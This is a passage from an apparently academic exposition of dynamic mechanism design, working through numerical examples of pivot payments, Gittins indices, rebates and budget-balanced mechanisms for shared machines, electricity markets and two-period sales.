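Lying in the first period doesn't help B either. If he understates the value he expects, A goes first and B gains nothing. If he overstates it, he gets the machine on the same terms as before.

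A never pays, because the planner gives the machine to B first whether or not A is there, and A uses it in the second period only when B has no use for it. Her expected gain is 3, which again equals her marginal contribution, because B alone would have had 10. The planner collects the remaining 9 of the 13.

B gains 1 only on average. If the machine turns out to be worthless to him, he has paid 6 for nothing and wishes he had let A go first. He still has no reason to lie or leave then, because neither would get his 6 back.

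A second-price auction in each period would treat the two decisions separately. If both users bid what they expect the machine to be worth in the current period, A wins both periods with 6 against 5, for a total value of 12, and B never finds out whether the machine suits him. This format also gives B a reason to overbid in the first period, just as separate power auctions gave a plant a reason to bid below its start-up cost.

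An agent may have to pay even when nobody uses the machine. Bergemann and Välimäki (2017), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, discuss an object that the planner can assign only once, to one of two bidders, when one of them is about to learn her value without using it. In the present example, suppose the machine will work only once, B will learn his value next period even without using it, and $\delta=0.9$. Waiting is worth $0.9\times8=7.2$, more than the 6 from giving the machine to A at once. During the wait, B pays 0.6 for delaying A's payoff of 6, and A pays 0.5 for delaying B's expected payoff of 5.

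When several users each have one task for the machine, each user also pays for the delay she imposes on the others. Suppose the tasks are worth 10, 6 and 4, each takes one period, and $\delta=0.9$. The planner runs them in that order. The first user delays the other two by one period, so she pays $0.6+0.36=0.96$. If only one slot were for sale, she would pay 6, the value of the task she displaces. The second user pays 0.4 and the third pays nothing. Bergemann and Välimäki note that a static mechanism could also handle this case, because users have all their private information at the start. A static mechanism cannot reach the efficient outcome once users learn over time.

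### When each user is a separate problem

With two users and two periods, the planner can compare all the plans by hand, but the number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of users. The calculation is far easier if only the current user's state changes and there is no final period. Mathematicians call this case a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds.

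John Gittins showed in the 1970s that the planner can then calculate one number for each user, without looking at the others, and give the machine to the user with the highest number. The Gittins index is

$$g_i(\theta_i)=\max_{\tau}\;\frac{E\big[\sum_{s=0}^{\tau}\delta^{s}v_i(\theta_{i,s})\big]}{E\big[\sum_{s=0}^{\tau}\delta^{s}\big]},$$

where $v_i(\theta_{i,s})$ is the user's payoff from his use number $s$, counting from zero, and $\tau$ is a rule for when to stop. The index is the best average payoff per discounted period that a user can offer if the planner may take the machine back at any time.

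Suppose A and B share the machine for ever and $\delta=0.9$. A's index is 6. The best stopping rule for B is to try him once and stop if the machine is worthless to him. The trial yields 5 on average. With probability one half, the planner continues and collects 10 in every later period, which has a discounted value of 90. The numerator of B's index is therefore $5+45=50$. The denominator is the expected discounted time, $1+4.5=5.5$, so the index is about 9.09. The planner should try B even if A's value is known to be 9, because a failed trial loses A's value for only one period, while the gain from a successful trial lasts for ever.

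*Dynamic Efficient Auctions* (Bergemann and Valimaki, 2007), an earlier account of the mechanism, shows that the payments also take a simple form. While agent $i$ uses the machine, the others' states do not change, so he delays them by exactly one period and pays $(1-\delta)W_{-i}$. The others pay nothing, because the user with the highest index would get the machine with or without them.

With two users, the price is what the other user currently expects the machine to be worth. Suppose a third user, C, is certain to get 9.5 per period. C has the highest index and keeps the machine for good. Without C, the planner would try B and fall back on A if necessary, which is worth $5+0.9\times(0.5\times100+0.5\times60)=77$. C therefore pays 7.7 per period. This is more than either rival currently expects to get from the machine, because the price includes the value of being able to switch between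 them. It is less than B's index of 9.09, so charging C the second-highest index would be too much. The price stays the same as long as C keeps the machine, whatever C learns about it.

These simple payments depend on the assumption that only the current user learns. If users also learn while waiting, removing a loser can change who should have the machine today, and that loser then has to pay.

*Optimal Coordinated Planning Amongst Self-Interested Agents with Private State* (Cavallo, Parkes and Singh 2012, first presented in 2006) had addressed the same problem with a different charge. One of its examples is a taxi dispatcher who knows how taxis move and how much fares pay, but has to ask the drivers where they are. In each period, the planner pays each agent an amount equal to the others' total current payoffs. To recover the money, the planner also charges each agent a constant amount,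 calculated at the start from the others' expected payoffs under the efficient policy. No later report affects this charge, so honesty remains optimal, and the payments sum to zero on average.

The drawback is that an agent may later want to leave. In their example, agent 2 earns 0.4 per period, and agent 1 will earn either 1 in every period or nothing in every period, with equal probability. Agent 2 also receives whatever agent 1 earns and pays a charge of 0.5, so it ends up with 0.9 per period if agent 1 earns 1 and −0.1 if agent 1 earns nothing. Under the dynamic pivot mechanism, agent 2 would pay nothing and keep 0.4 in both cases, because it does agent 1 no harm.

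Recalculating the charge from the current states would not be enough because, as Cavallo and his co-authors point out, an agent could then lie to steer the others into poor states and so reduce its later charges. Bergemann and Välimäki's payment removes this incentive because an agent whose report lowers the others' prospects pays for the reduction immediately.

The 2006 work also shows how to divide the computation. Each agent calculates its own Gittins indices, and the planner only compares them. The indices identify the best user but not the value of the efficient policy, which the planner needs to set the charges. The planner therefore simulates what would have happened without each agent and bases the charges on the simulated payoffs. Even one simulated path gives the right charge on average, and more paths reduce the variation. Agent $i$ has no reason to distort its indices because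 it takes no part in the simulation that sets its own charge.

An agent has less incentive to be truthful in its reports for the other agents' simulations. These reports don't affect its own payoff, so it neither gains nor loses by lying. Cavallo and colleagues acknowledge that lies in these simulations would lower the others' charges and could leave the planner with a deficit.

### Users who come and go

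A fixed list of users can still allow for arrivals and departures. Bergemann and Välimäki treat a user who has not yet arrived as being in an inactive state, in which every decision is worth zero to him. He moves in or out of this state at random, and only he observes the change. Hiding an arrival is then a false report of his state, which the proof above already covers.

In a different approach, each agent reports only once, on arrival. *An MDP-Based Approach to Online Mechanism Design* (Parkes and Singh, 2003) uses the example of a coffee house that allocates wireless channels to its customers. A customer's type consists of an arrival time, a departure time and a value for each sequence of decisions, such as 50 cents for any ten-minute connection in the next half hour. Under the paper's online VCG mechanism, a customer pays as soon as the planner has made every decision that matters to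 him. He pays the value he reported for those decisions, minus the increase in expected total payoff caused by his arrival. An honest customer's utility therefore equals that increase.

The payment depends on the claimed arrival time, so a customer might hope to gain by announcing himself late. Suppose the coffee house has one session left to assign in either of two periods. A customer arrives in the first period and values the session at 5. With probability 0.5, a second customer who values it at 10 arrives in the second period. The planner should wait and serve whoever values the session more, for an expected total value of 7.5. Without the first customer, the expected total would be 5, so his utility is the difference, 2.5. If he gets the session, he pays 2.5, and if he does not, he receives 2.5.

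If he hides until the second period, the planner already knows by then whether the rival has come. He adds nothing if she has and 5 if she has not, so he again adds 2.5 on average. Parkes and Singh prove that this holds generally. Announcing himself late can lower the expected total both with and without him, but by the same amount.

But the planner must be able to postpone decisions. If the coffee house had to accept or refuse each customer on arrival, the first customer would add nothing, because selling to him yields 5 and holding the session for the rival also yields 5 on average. He could raise his expected utility from 0 to 2.5 by hiding for one period, which would make the planner wait. Parkes and Singh show that honesty fails whenever customers can wait and postponing a decision would improve the policy.

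They also assume that customers' types are independent draws from a known distribution, so one arrival does not help predict the next. Suppose instead that early customers are a sign of a busy day, and the rival comes with probability 0.5 after an early arrival and 0.1 otherwise. A passer-by who has no use for the session could then register early. The planner would calculate an expected total of 5 with him and 1 without him, and would pay him the difference, 4, for customers he did not bring. If the planner used the higher probability in both calculations, the total without him would depend on his report, which the Groves argument does not allow.

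Even with independent arrivals, honesty is only a Bayesian Nash equilibrium here, because the planner's forecasts are wrong if other customers lie. Customers don't expect to lose by participating if a newcomer never lowers the expected total value. This is true of a customer the planner can ignore, but not of a robot that blocks other robots. The planner expects no deficit if newcomers can only make the others worse off. That condition fails when newcomers also bring resources, as sellers do in static trade.

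Some users stay in the system but become unreachable for a while. Cavallo, Parkes and Singh extended the dynamic pivot mechanism in 2007 to agents who at times can neither communicate nor pay, according to Cavallo's *Efficiency and Redistribution in Dynamic Mechanism Design* (2008). Such users can pay later without any change in incentives if the payment's discounted value stays the same. With $\delta=0.9$, a user who owes 6 today can pay 6.67 next period instead. But a user who has no further use for the machine may not come back to pay.

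### Which other payment rules would work

Because payments can be moved between periods, many payment rules give the same incentives. Bergemann and Välimäki single out one by requiring efficient exit, meaning that an agent who can no longer affect any decision neither pays nor receives anything more. They prove that if the agents' preferences are diverse enough, the dynamic pivot mechanism is the only efficient mechanism with efficient exit in which honesty and participation are both optimal in every period, whatever the others' current states.

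Without the exit condition, the question is the one that Green, Laffont and Holmström answered for a single decision. In a dynamic Groves mechanism, agent $i$'s expected discounted payments from now on add up to

$$\Phi_i(\theta_{-i})-V_{-i}(\theta),$$

where $V_{-i}$ is the others' expected payoff under the efficient policy and $\Phi_i$ is a term that he cannot influence. Setting $\Phi_i=W_{-i}$ gives the dynamic pivot mechanism. Setting it to zero gives what economists call the team mechanism, which pays every agent the others' whole payoff.

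Cavallo proved that if agents may have any valuations, these are the only efficient mechanisms that make honesty a periodic ex post equilibrium. His proof covers payments that depend only on current reports. Under any other rule, an agent could switch from one way of reporting to another and raise his expected transfers by more than the change in the others' payoffs, say by an extra 1. Cavallo constructs an agent for whom the efficient plan is ahead by only 0.5 in total payoff when the two resulting plans are compared. This agent gains 0.5 by reporting in the way that leads to the worse plan, so the rule does not make honesty optimal.

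The construction requires that valuations be chosen freely, which a real problem may not allow. Yoon extended the result to restricted sets of valuations by studying agents who lie consistently. Such an agent first reports a false state, then keeps reporting the states that would have followed from it, given the chance events he actually observes. The planner cannot distinguish him from an honest agent who started in that state. The sequence of reports then works like a single report, and the agent's expected total payoff like a static valuation, so the static proofs still apply.

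Yoon gives a condition on the derivatives of these total valuations that is necessary and sufficient for uniqueness. It holds, for example, if the valuations are continuously differentiable and bounded at each state, and the possible states form an open, connected set. A typical case is a buyer whose value for a good next period is a fraction of today's value plus a random term.

### Giving the money back

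The dynamic pivot mechanism can be expensive for its users. Cavallo proved that, with unrestricted valuations, no other efficient mechanism with the same guarantees of honesty and participation raises more money. If the planner charged agent $i$ more than $W_{-i}$ in total, the agent would lose by taking part when it added nothing to the group. In Cavallo's simulations of bandit problems, users kept only about 10–20% of the value the machine created.

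That may suit an auctioneer, but it suits a city much less if the "machine" is Cavallo's example of a mobile clinic that goes to a different poor neighbourhood each week. The city wants honest reports about who needs the clinic, without taxing the neighbourhoods that use it.

His solution for bandit problems gives each of the $n$ users $1/n$ of the money that the planner would have collected without that user. A user without the machine this period receives $1/n$ of the payment that the planner would have collected this period in his absence. The user with the machine receives $(1-\delta)/n$ times the whole discounted stream of payments that the planner would have collected without him.

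For A, B and C with $\delta=0.9$, the amounts per period are as follows.

| User | Expected value per use | Gittins index | Payment | Rebate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1.67 |
| B | 5 | 9.09 | 0 | 2.00 |
| C | 9.5 | 9.5 | 7.70 | 1.10 |

Without A, C would pay 5 per period, so A's rebate is a third of that, or 1.67. Without B, C would pay 6 per period, so B's rebate is 2. Without C, B would pay 6 for his trial and 6 in every later period if the machine suited him. If it did not, A would pay nothing. These payments have an expected discounted value of 33, so C's rebate is $0.1\times33/3=1.10$. With the rebates, the users together keep about 69% of the value of 9.5, up from 19%.

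C could raise today's rebate from 1.10 to 2 by pretending to have no use for the machine. B would then get his trial, and if it failed, C's later rebates would drop to zero. The expected total of C's rebates is 11 either way. In a bandit problem, the others' states stay fixed while C uses the machine, and the rest of the time they do exactly what they would have done without C. C's use therefore only postpones the stream of payments that would occur without C, and the rebate of 1.10 makes up for the delay. Since no report can change the expected total, the rebates don't change the incentives for honesty.

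The planner still runs no deficit, because each rebate is at most $1/n$ of what the current user pays. The mechanism violates efficient exit, since users who no longer affect any decision keep receiving money. Cavallo regards this as harmless, because users who will only receive money cannot avoid any payments by leaving.

He tested the rebates on groups of three to ten users who were learning their chances of success, with $\delta=0.8$ and 100 random cases for each group size. The users kept most of the value the machine created. When their valuations came from a normal distribution, and so were more alike, even a group of four kept about 95% of it.

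## An electricity market in which each firm's state changes at random

Users of the shared machine had reason to be honest only if they expected the others to be honest as well. Firms in an electricity market may not want to rely on their competitors like this, so Ma and Kumar looked for payments that would make honesty a dominant strategy. They return to the power market in which the operator settled the schedule in advance, but now a chance event $w_i(k)$, such as a gust of wind, also affects each firm's next state:

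$$s_i(k+1)=g_i\big(s_i(k),a_i(k),w_i(k)\big).$$

The chance events are independent across firms, and only firm $i$ sees firm $i$'s state. The operator knows everything else, including the payoff functions, the dynamics and the probabilities. In each period the firms report their states and the operator revises the plan, keeping production equal to consumption.

### A forecast that later reports do not fit

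Suppose a power line can serve one firm today and one tomorrow. Firm $i$ values a slot at 9 today and 3 tomorrow. Firm $j$ earns nothing from today's slot, but says it needs the slot to heat a furnace for an order that may arrive tomorrow. If the operator serves $j$ today, tomorrow's slot will be worth either 20 or 0 to $j$, with equal probability. If the operator doesn't serve $j$ today, tomorrow's slot will be worth nothing to $j$.

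Serving $i$ on both days yields 12. Serving $j$ today yields 11.5, because tomorrow the operator would serve $j$ if the order arrives and $i$ if it does not. The efficient policy therefore serves $i$ today. Under the dynamic pivot mechanism, $i$ pays for what $j$ loses. Without $i$, $j$ could expect 10, but it can expect nothing once $i$ has today's slot, so $i$ pays 10 today and nothing tomorrow. Firm $i$ ends up with $9-10+3=2$.

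If $i$ claims that today's slot is worth only 8, the operator compares 11 with 11.5 and serves $j$. Firm $i$ then pays nothing and gets tomorrow's slot only if $j$ reports 0. The table shows $i$'s expected utility.

| Value $i$ reports for today | $j$ reports 20 or 0 with equal probability | $j$ always reports 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (honest) | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 3 |

In the last column, firm $j$ knows that no order is coming, but it lies today and tells the truth tomorrow. The operator has charged $i$ 10 based on a forecast that $j$'s later report will not match, and $i$ can avoid the charge by understating its value. Firm $i$ gains by doing so whenever it believes the probability that $j$ will report 0 is above two thirds.

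In the example of the two bridges, honesty stopped being a dominant strategy because the third neighbour reacted to the first decision. Here firm $j$ doesn't react to anything, but Ma and Kumar explain that honesty is still optimal for firm $i$ only if any lies $j$ tells are consistent. This means that after a false report, each later report must be the state that would have followed from the false one, given the chance events $j$ really observes.

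Firm $j$ gains nothing by behaving like this. If $i$ is honest, the false claim makes no difference to $j$. If $i$ reports 8, $j$ pays 8 for a slot it cannot use. But honesty is a dominant strategy only if it is best even against such a firm.

A different Groves payment would not solve the problem. Under the team mechanism, the operator would pay $i$ whatever payoff $j$ reports each day. In the example, $i$ would then get 12 by being honest and only 3 by understating its value. But if $j$ claims that the order would be worth 30, the operator serves $j$ today, because the expected total of 16.5 exceeds 12. If $i$ expects $j$ to report 0 tomorrow, it would expect to get 3 by being honest, but could get 12 by claiming that today's slot is worth 14.

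Ma and Kumar conjecture that no efficient mechanism can make honesty a dominant strategy under general random dynamics. The conjecture covers even this case, in which the operator knows everything except the firms' current states, but they have not proved it. The examples show only that particular payment rules fail, so some other rule might still work.

Under the conditions of Cavallo's and Yoon's uniqueness results, any rule that makes honesty dominant must be a dynamic Groves mechanism, because it also makes honesty a periodic ex post equilibrium. However, these results determine only what an agent expects to pay when the others are honest. They leave open how payments depend on reports that contradict earlier forecasts, and a proof of the conjecture would have to rule out every possibility.

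### Checking forecasts over many days

The operator cannot catch $j$ in a single round, because 0 is one of the two outcomes $j$ announced. If the same market repeats and $j$ reports 0 ten times in a row, the reports become hard to believe, since an honest firm would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so. Satchidanandan and Dahleh (2022) use this idea in *Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Repeated Stochastic Games* to build a mechanism for electricity markets that operate every day.

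Each day has two stages. The operator first makes a decision using the probabilities that firms have announced. Firms then report what happened, and the operator adjusts the decision. Each firm makes the usual VCG payment, calculated from the announced probabilities. If the payoff it reports for the day is higher than the operator forecast, the firm also pays the difference, and if it is lower, the firm receives the difference.

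In the slot example, this second payment removes $i$'s gain from lying. If $i$ claims 8 and $j$ always reports 0, $i$ gets a slot worth 3 every time. But the operator had forecast an average of 1.5, so $i$ has to return the other 1.5, which leaves it with less than the 2 it would have earned by being honest.

The second payment also gives a firm a reason to understate its payoffs, so the operator checks how often it reports each outcome. After $l$ rounds, the frequencies must lie within a margin $r(l)$ of the announced probabilities. One margin that meets the paper's conditions is

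$$r(l)=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2l^2)}{2l}} .$$

The margin shrinks slightly more slowly than the random variation in an honest firm's reports. With this margin, a firm that announces equal probabilities and then always reports 0 incurs a penalty in every round from the eleventh on. A second test penalises firms whose reports are correlated with other firms' reports.

The penalties grow faster than the number of rounds. An honest firm incurs only finitely many of them, so its long-run average penalty is zero, while a firm that keeps failing the tests has an infinite average loss. Satchidanandan and Dahleh prove that honesty is a firm's best strategy as long as the other firms use strategies that do not bankrupt them. This is almost as strong as dominance, but it applies only to long-run averages, so gains or losses over any fixed number of days do not count. The outcomes must also be independent from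 one day to the next, which rules out a battery whose charge carries over.

### Paying for each shock separately

Ma and Kumar found an exception that doesn't require repetition, which they first presented in Ma and Kumar (2018), *The Strategic LQG System*. The firms have linear dynamics and quadratic payoffs:

$$s_i(k+1)=\alpha_i s_i(k)+\beta_i a_i(k)+w_i(k),$$

$$F_i=-q_i\,s_i(k)^2-r_i\,a_i(k)^2 ,$$

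with $q_i\ge 0$ and $r_i>0$. The state could be the difference between a battery's charge and its target. The shocks $w_i(k)$ are Gaussian, meaning that they follow a normal distribution. They average zero and are independent of one another. Engineers call this a linear-quadratic-Gaussian, or LQG, system. The operator knows the four parameters of every firm.

Each period, a firm reports only its newest shock instead of its whole state. The operator keeps the existing plan and adds the changes to current and future actions that best deal with the new shocks, assuming that no more will follow. The plan consists of layers, one for each date on which shocks arrived. Each layer starts with the shocks of its date and develops without further noise. The layers add up to the firms' states and actions.

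The operator also pays for each layer separately. Let $s_j(k|d)$ and $a_j(k|d)$ be the state and action that the operator plans in period $d$ for firm $j$ in period $k$. In period $d$, firm $i$ receives

$$t_i(d)=\sum_{j\neq i}\sum_{k=d}^{T}\Big[F_j\big(s_j(k|d),a_j(k|d)\big)-F_j\big(s_j(k|d-1),a_j(k|d-1)\big)\Big]+h_i .$$

The bracketed term is the change in firm $j$'s forecast payoff since the previous period, and $h_i$ depends only on the other firms' reports. The first period has no earlier forecast to subtract. Over the whole horizon, the changes add up to the other firms' total payoff, calculated from their reports.

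Two batteries show why this separates the periods. Let all four parameters equal 1 for both firms, and suppose one more period follows the current one. If the operator moves an amount $a$ from the second battery to the first, the part of the total payoff that still depends on $a$ is

$$-2a^2-(s_1+a)^2-(s_2-a)^2 .$$

This is highest at $a=(s_2-s_1)/4$, so the operator should move a quarter of the gap between the two states. The quarter is a feedback gain, the number by which a controller multiplies the state to find the best action. It depends on the parameters and the number of periods left, but not on the state.

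Suppose the operator expected yesterday that today's gap would be 8 and planned to transfer 2. If new shocks widen the gap to 12, the operator should add 1 to the planned transfer, making it 3. The operator would also add 1 if the expected gap had been 80 and the same shocks had widened it to 84. Because shocks average zero, these adjustments average zero, whatever the firms have reported before.

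Payoffs contain squares of sums of layers. In the expansion of each square, the product of today's layer and a future one averages to zero, and the future layer's own square doesn't depend on today's report. Today's report therefore doesn't affect what a firm expects to gain or pay because of future shocks. This leaves a one-shot Groves problem, in which honesty is optimal. The slot market can't be separated this way, because serving $i$ today eliminates the chance that $j$ will have a slot worth 20 tomorrow.

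If the shocks are independent and average zero but are not Gaussian, honesty remains optimal. But in this case Ma and Kumar guarantee only the best result achievable with linear rules, and a nonlinear rule might do better.

### What a rational firm assumes

The proof works backwards from the last period and assumes that firms are rational. In the last period, a rational firm uses its dominant strategy if it has exactly one. In earlier periods it does the same, assuming that every firm, including itself, will be rational later. Each firm therefore allows for others lying now but expects honest reports from the next period on. The resulting guarantee is weaker than dominance in a one-shot decision.

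The assumption would not solve the problem in the slot market, which arises because $j$'s honest report tomorrow contradicts its earlier lie. Layers avoid this conflict because the operator never asks for the whole state again. If $j$ lies about today's shock and reports later shocks truthfully, the later reports do not contradict the lie.

It is less clear that a firm that has lied would report later shocks truthfully. Suppose both batteries are on target, but firm 2 claims a shock of 8. If firm 1 is honest, the operator moves 2 units to it. Firm 1 could prevent this by also claiming a shock of 8. Telling the truth instead of blocking the transfer raises firm 1's expected utility by 16 if firm 2's next report is honest, but lowers it by 16 if firm 2 subtracts 8 from its next report to undo the lie.

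When more decisions remain, firm 2 has good reason to undo its lie, because the operator would otherwise keep planning for a charge that the battery doesn't have. Ma and Kumar's proof doesn't cover this possibility, since it assumes that a firm's own earlier reports were true. Their result therefore depends on firms expecting honest reports of new shocks even from a competitor that has just lied.

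### Firms that cannot see their own state exactly

A firm's sensors may also be imprecise. Ma and Kumar extend the mechanism to firms that observe a linear function of their state with Gaussian noise added. Each firm keeps a best estimate of its state and revises it after every reading. Suppose a firm forecasts a state of 5, its sensor shows 7, and it considers the two equally reliable. It raises its estimate to 6 and reports the revision of 1 instead of a shock.

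These revisions average zero and are independent over time, so they can replace the shocks in the proof. The remaining error lowers the firm's expected payoff, but by an amount that no decision can change. The operator can therefore plan as if the estimates were exact.

### When the operator does not know the parameters

The periods no longer separate if firms also report their own parameters at the start, because those reports determine the feedback gain and therefore how the operator responds to every later shock.

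Ma and Kumar give an example with four firms and four periods. If the operator knows the parameters and every firm is honest, firm 1's expected utility is 0.629. If firm 1 instead reports its own parameters and the other firms remain honest, it can raise its expected utility to 0.631 by claiming that $q_1$ is 1.3 instead of 1 and then always reporting a shock of zero.

The difference is only 0.3%, and it is hard to reconcile with the payment rule. When the other firms are honest, firm 1 receives a Groves payment over the whole horizon, so its expected utility should be highest if it is honest too. The extra 0.002 may be a numerical error, or the calculation may have used slightly different payments.

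There is also a more general reason for concern. A firm that has misstated its parameters gets a plan that doesn't suit it, so it may misreport later shocks to correct the plan. The other firms can then no longer assume that its reports are fresh shocks averaging zero, so the argument that honesty is best for them fails. Ma and Kumar conjecture that no mechanism can make honesty dominant in this case either.

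The proposed remedy is to learn the parameters in the day-ahead market. Many grid operators already run a day-ahead market, in which firms commit to trades, and a real-time market, in which they settle the differences. If the day-ahead market involves no chance events, a single VCG payment for the whole schedule makes honest reporting a dominant strategy. The operator could then use the reported parameters for the layered payments the next day, provided the parameters have not changed.

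But the proof for the day-ahead market assumes that reports affect nothing outside that market. A firm that knows its report will also affect the next day's payments has to consider both markets together, and Ma and Kumar do not analyse that combined problem.

### Scaling the payments to avoid a deficit

The pivot payments still leave the operator with a deficit, as in static trade. Ma and Kumar's solution is to multiply one term of the pivot payment by a constant $c$. Let $W$ be the highest total payoff and $H_i$ the highest total payoff the others could have without firm $i$. In a market with a single period, firm $i$ pays

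$$p_i=c\,H_i-\sum_{j\neq i}F_j(a_j^*).$$

Since $cH_i$ doesn't depend on firm $i$'s report, this is still a Groves payment and honesty remains dominant. With $N$ firms, the payments add up to $c\sum_iH_i-(N-1)W$, which must not be negative if the operator is to avoid a deficit. An honest firm's utility is $W-cH_i$, which must not be negative if the firm is to take part. Let $H_{\max}$ be the largest of the $H_i$. If $W$ and all the $H_i$ are positive, both requirements hold when

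$$\frac{(N-1)W}{\sum_iH_i}\;\le\;c\;\le\;\frac{W}{H_{\max}} .$$

Such a $c$ exists if $(N-1)H_{\max}\le\sum_iH_i$, which Ma and Kumar call the market power balance condition. The firm with the largest $H_i$ is the one whose absence would hurt the others least, and it is the first to leave if $c$ is too high. Under this condition, $H_{\max}$ can exceed the average $H_i$ by at most a fraction $1/(N-1)$ of that average, which is a third for four firms but about 1% for a hundred.

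In their example, two producers and two consumers trade in a single period, and $c$ must lie between 1.13 and 1.19. The table shows the results under the ordinary pivot payments ($c=1$) and under scaled payments ($c=1.14$).

| Firm | Power traded | Best total without it | Utility, $c=1$ | Utility, $c=1.14$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producer 1 | 0.86 | 1.76 | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Producer 2 | 0.70 | 2.08 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
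| Consumer 3 | 0.53 | 2.35 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Consumer 4 | 1.03 | 1.23 | 1.56 | 1.39 |

Trade creates a total payoff of 2.79. The ordinary pivot payments give the firms more than this, leaving the operator with a deficit of 0.95. With $c=1.14$, the operator has a surplus of 0.09 and every firm still gains. With $c=1.2$, consumer 3 would lose 0.04 and leave the market.

The condition can fail after a modest change. If the cost of producer 2's first unit of power rises from 1.2, its value in this example, to 2.0, the others can do almost as well without producer 2, and no value of $c$ meets both requirements. Ma and Kumar see this as an economic reason to combine small customers into larger buyers, as electricity retailers already do.

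The same scaling works for layered payments, with expected payoffs in place of deterministic ones. The operator then avoids a deficit only on average, and firms may lose money in a particular run. The expected total must also be positive, which is impossible if every payoff is a purely quadratic loss, as it is for the two batteries. The firms' payoffs therefore need to include some benefit from trading.

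Ma and Kumar also compare the scaled payments with payments at the market price, which is 2.73 per unit in the example. With $c=1.18$, every firm pays or receives an amount within 6% of what it would at the market price. As the number of firms grows, $c$ approaches 1 and the difference disappears, if the balance condition still holds.

The operator has to choose $c$ without using the current reports, because otherwise a firm could influence $cH_i$ and the Groves argument would fail. Since the market runs every day, the operator could learn which values work. But firms that understand this might misreport today to get a lower $c$ in future, and Ma and Kumar leave how to prevent this to later research.

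## A two-period sale in which the payments must sum to zero

Scaled pivot payments can keep an operator out of deficit, but someone outside the market still has to collect any money left over. Two firms contracting with each other usually have no such third party, so one receives whatever the other pays and the payments must sum to zero. Athey and Segal (2007), in *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, showed how to balance payments this way when agents keep learning new private information. The guarantee is weaker, however, because honesty is best only on average, given what each agent expects of the others.

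### The sale

Their main example has a seller and a buyer who trade in two periods. Supplying a quantity $x$ in either period costs the seller $x^2/(2s)$, where his type $s$ measures his efficiency. He learns $s$ before the first period. Each unit is worth 1 to the buyer in the first period and $b$ in the second, and she learns $b$ between the periods.

One more unit costs about $x/s$ at a quantity $x$, so the efficient quantities are $s$ in the first period and $sb$ in the second. These quantities give the buyer a total value of $s(1+b^2)$ over both periods and cost the seller half as much. A more efficient seller has a higher total cost because he supplies more.

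Athey and Segal do not specify the probabilities. Suppose that $s$ can be any number from 0 to 12 and averages 6, that $b$ is equally likely to be 1 or 2, that the two are independent, and that nobody discounts the future. Then $b^2$ averages 2.5 and the expected total payoff is 10.5. The planner can simply be a contract that turns reports into quantities and payments.

The difficulty is that the first delivery reveals $s$ to the buyer before she reports $b$.

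### Paying for the average effect of a report

For a single decision, Kenneth Arrow and d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, solved the budget problem in 1979 with the expected-externality mechanism, or AGV. It pays each agent the payoff that the others can expect, given his report:

$$\xi_i(r_i)=E_{\theta_{-i}}\Big[\sum_{j\neq i}u_j\big(x^*(r_i,\theta_{-i}),\theta_j\big)\Big].$$

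The other agents share the cost of this payment equally, so agent $i$'s total transfer is

$$t_i(r)=\xi_i(r_i)-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\xi_j(r_j).$$

Agent $i$ receives $\xi_i$, and each of the other $n-1$ agents pays $1/(n-1)$ of it, so the transfers sum to zero. Agent $i$ can't influence the shares he pays, because they depend only on the others' reports. If the others are honest, $\xi_i$ equals the Groves sum on average, so honesty is best for him on average.

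This formula makes the payments in the bridge example sum to zero, which no Groves rule could do. A neighbour who reports a gain adds 7 to the others' expected payoff, and one who reports a loss adds 5, so the formula has each neighbour who reports a loss pay 1 to each who reports a gain. A neighbour who would lose 6 could raise his net transfer by 2 by claiming a gain, but this would change the decision half the time and cost him 3 on average. But if he knew that both other neighbours would report losses, he could claim a gain and collect 2 with no risk that the bridge would be built.

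The proof also requires independence, meaning that an agent's type gives him no information about the others' types. Otherwise, his expectation of their payoffs would differ from the planner's. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet called this condition "very restrictive", because it implies that everyone knows everyone else's beliefs. They proved that a weaker condition is enough when the number of types is finite. In *Balanced Bayesian Mechanisms*, d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet later found a condition more general than any in the earlier literature.

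### How learning undoes these payments

In the sale, AGV charges the buyer the seller's average cost, $3(1+b^2)$, which is 6 if she reports 1 and 15 if she reports 2. Suppose first that she had to report without knowing $s$. Reporting 2 instead of 1 would bring her 6 more units on average for an extra charge of 9. She would gain from this if a unit is worth 2 to her and lose if it is worth 1, so she would report honestly.

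Once she has seen the first delivery, she can do better. If it was 10 units, claiming a unit is worth 2 to her brings her 10 more units in the second period for the same extra charge of 9. She claims 2 even if a unit is worth only 1 to her, although the extra units cost the seller 15. If the first delivery was 2 units, claiming 2 brings her only 2 more units. She claims 1 even if a unit is worth 2 to her, because she gives up a value of 4 to save 9. The units she gives up would have cost the seller only 3.

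Charging her the seller's actual cost, calculated from the type he reported, makes her honest in both cases. Her charge then rises by 15 in the first and by 3 in the second. But the seller receives this charge, so he now gains by exaggerating.

Suppose his type is 4. If he reports it honestly, he receives 14 for the buyer's expected value, plus an average of 7 from her charge, and spends 7, which leaves him with 14. If he claims 6, he receives 21 plus 10.5 and spends 15.75, which leaves him with 15.75. The false claim lowers the expected total payoff from 7 to 5.25.

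Updating the forecast thus restores the buyer's incentive to report truthfully in the second period but removes the seller's in the first. Keeping the seller's report secret doesn't help, because the buyer still sees how much the seller delivers.

### Paying each agent the others' payoffs

The team mechanism would solve the problem if money could come from outside. It pays each agent the other agents' payoffs. In the sale, the planner would pay the seller the buyer's value and charge the buyer the seller's cost.

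The Groves argument also applies to whole plans. If the others are honest, an agent who lies receives the group's total payoff from a plan that the planner could also have chosen after honest reports, so he can't gain by lying. This is true even if he sees the others' current reports before making his own, so honesty is a periodic ex post equilibrium.

The planner needs very little information to calculate these payments. After each period, the agents can report the payoffs they actually received, and the planner pays each agent the sum of the payoffs the others reported.

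But this is expensive for the planner, who pays out $n-1$ times the total payoff when there are $n$ agents. In the sale, that is another 10.5 on average. Agents can also profit from coordinated lies, because the money comes from outside. In *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, Csóka (2021) considers two agents who each either gain 1,000 or lose 1 from a project. An agent who would lose 1 can claim to gain 1,000, which costs him at most 2 and earns the other agent about 1,000 from the planner. If they repeatedly do this for each other, both make large gains at the planner's expense.

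### Paying for changes in the forecast

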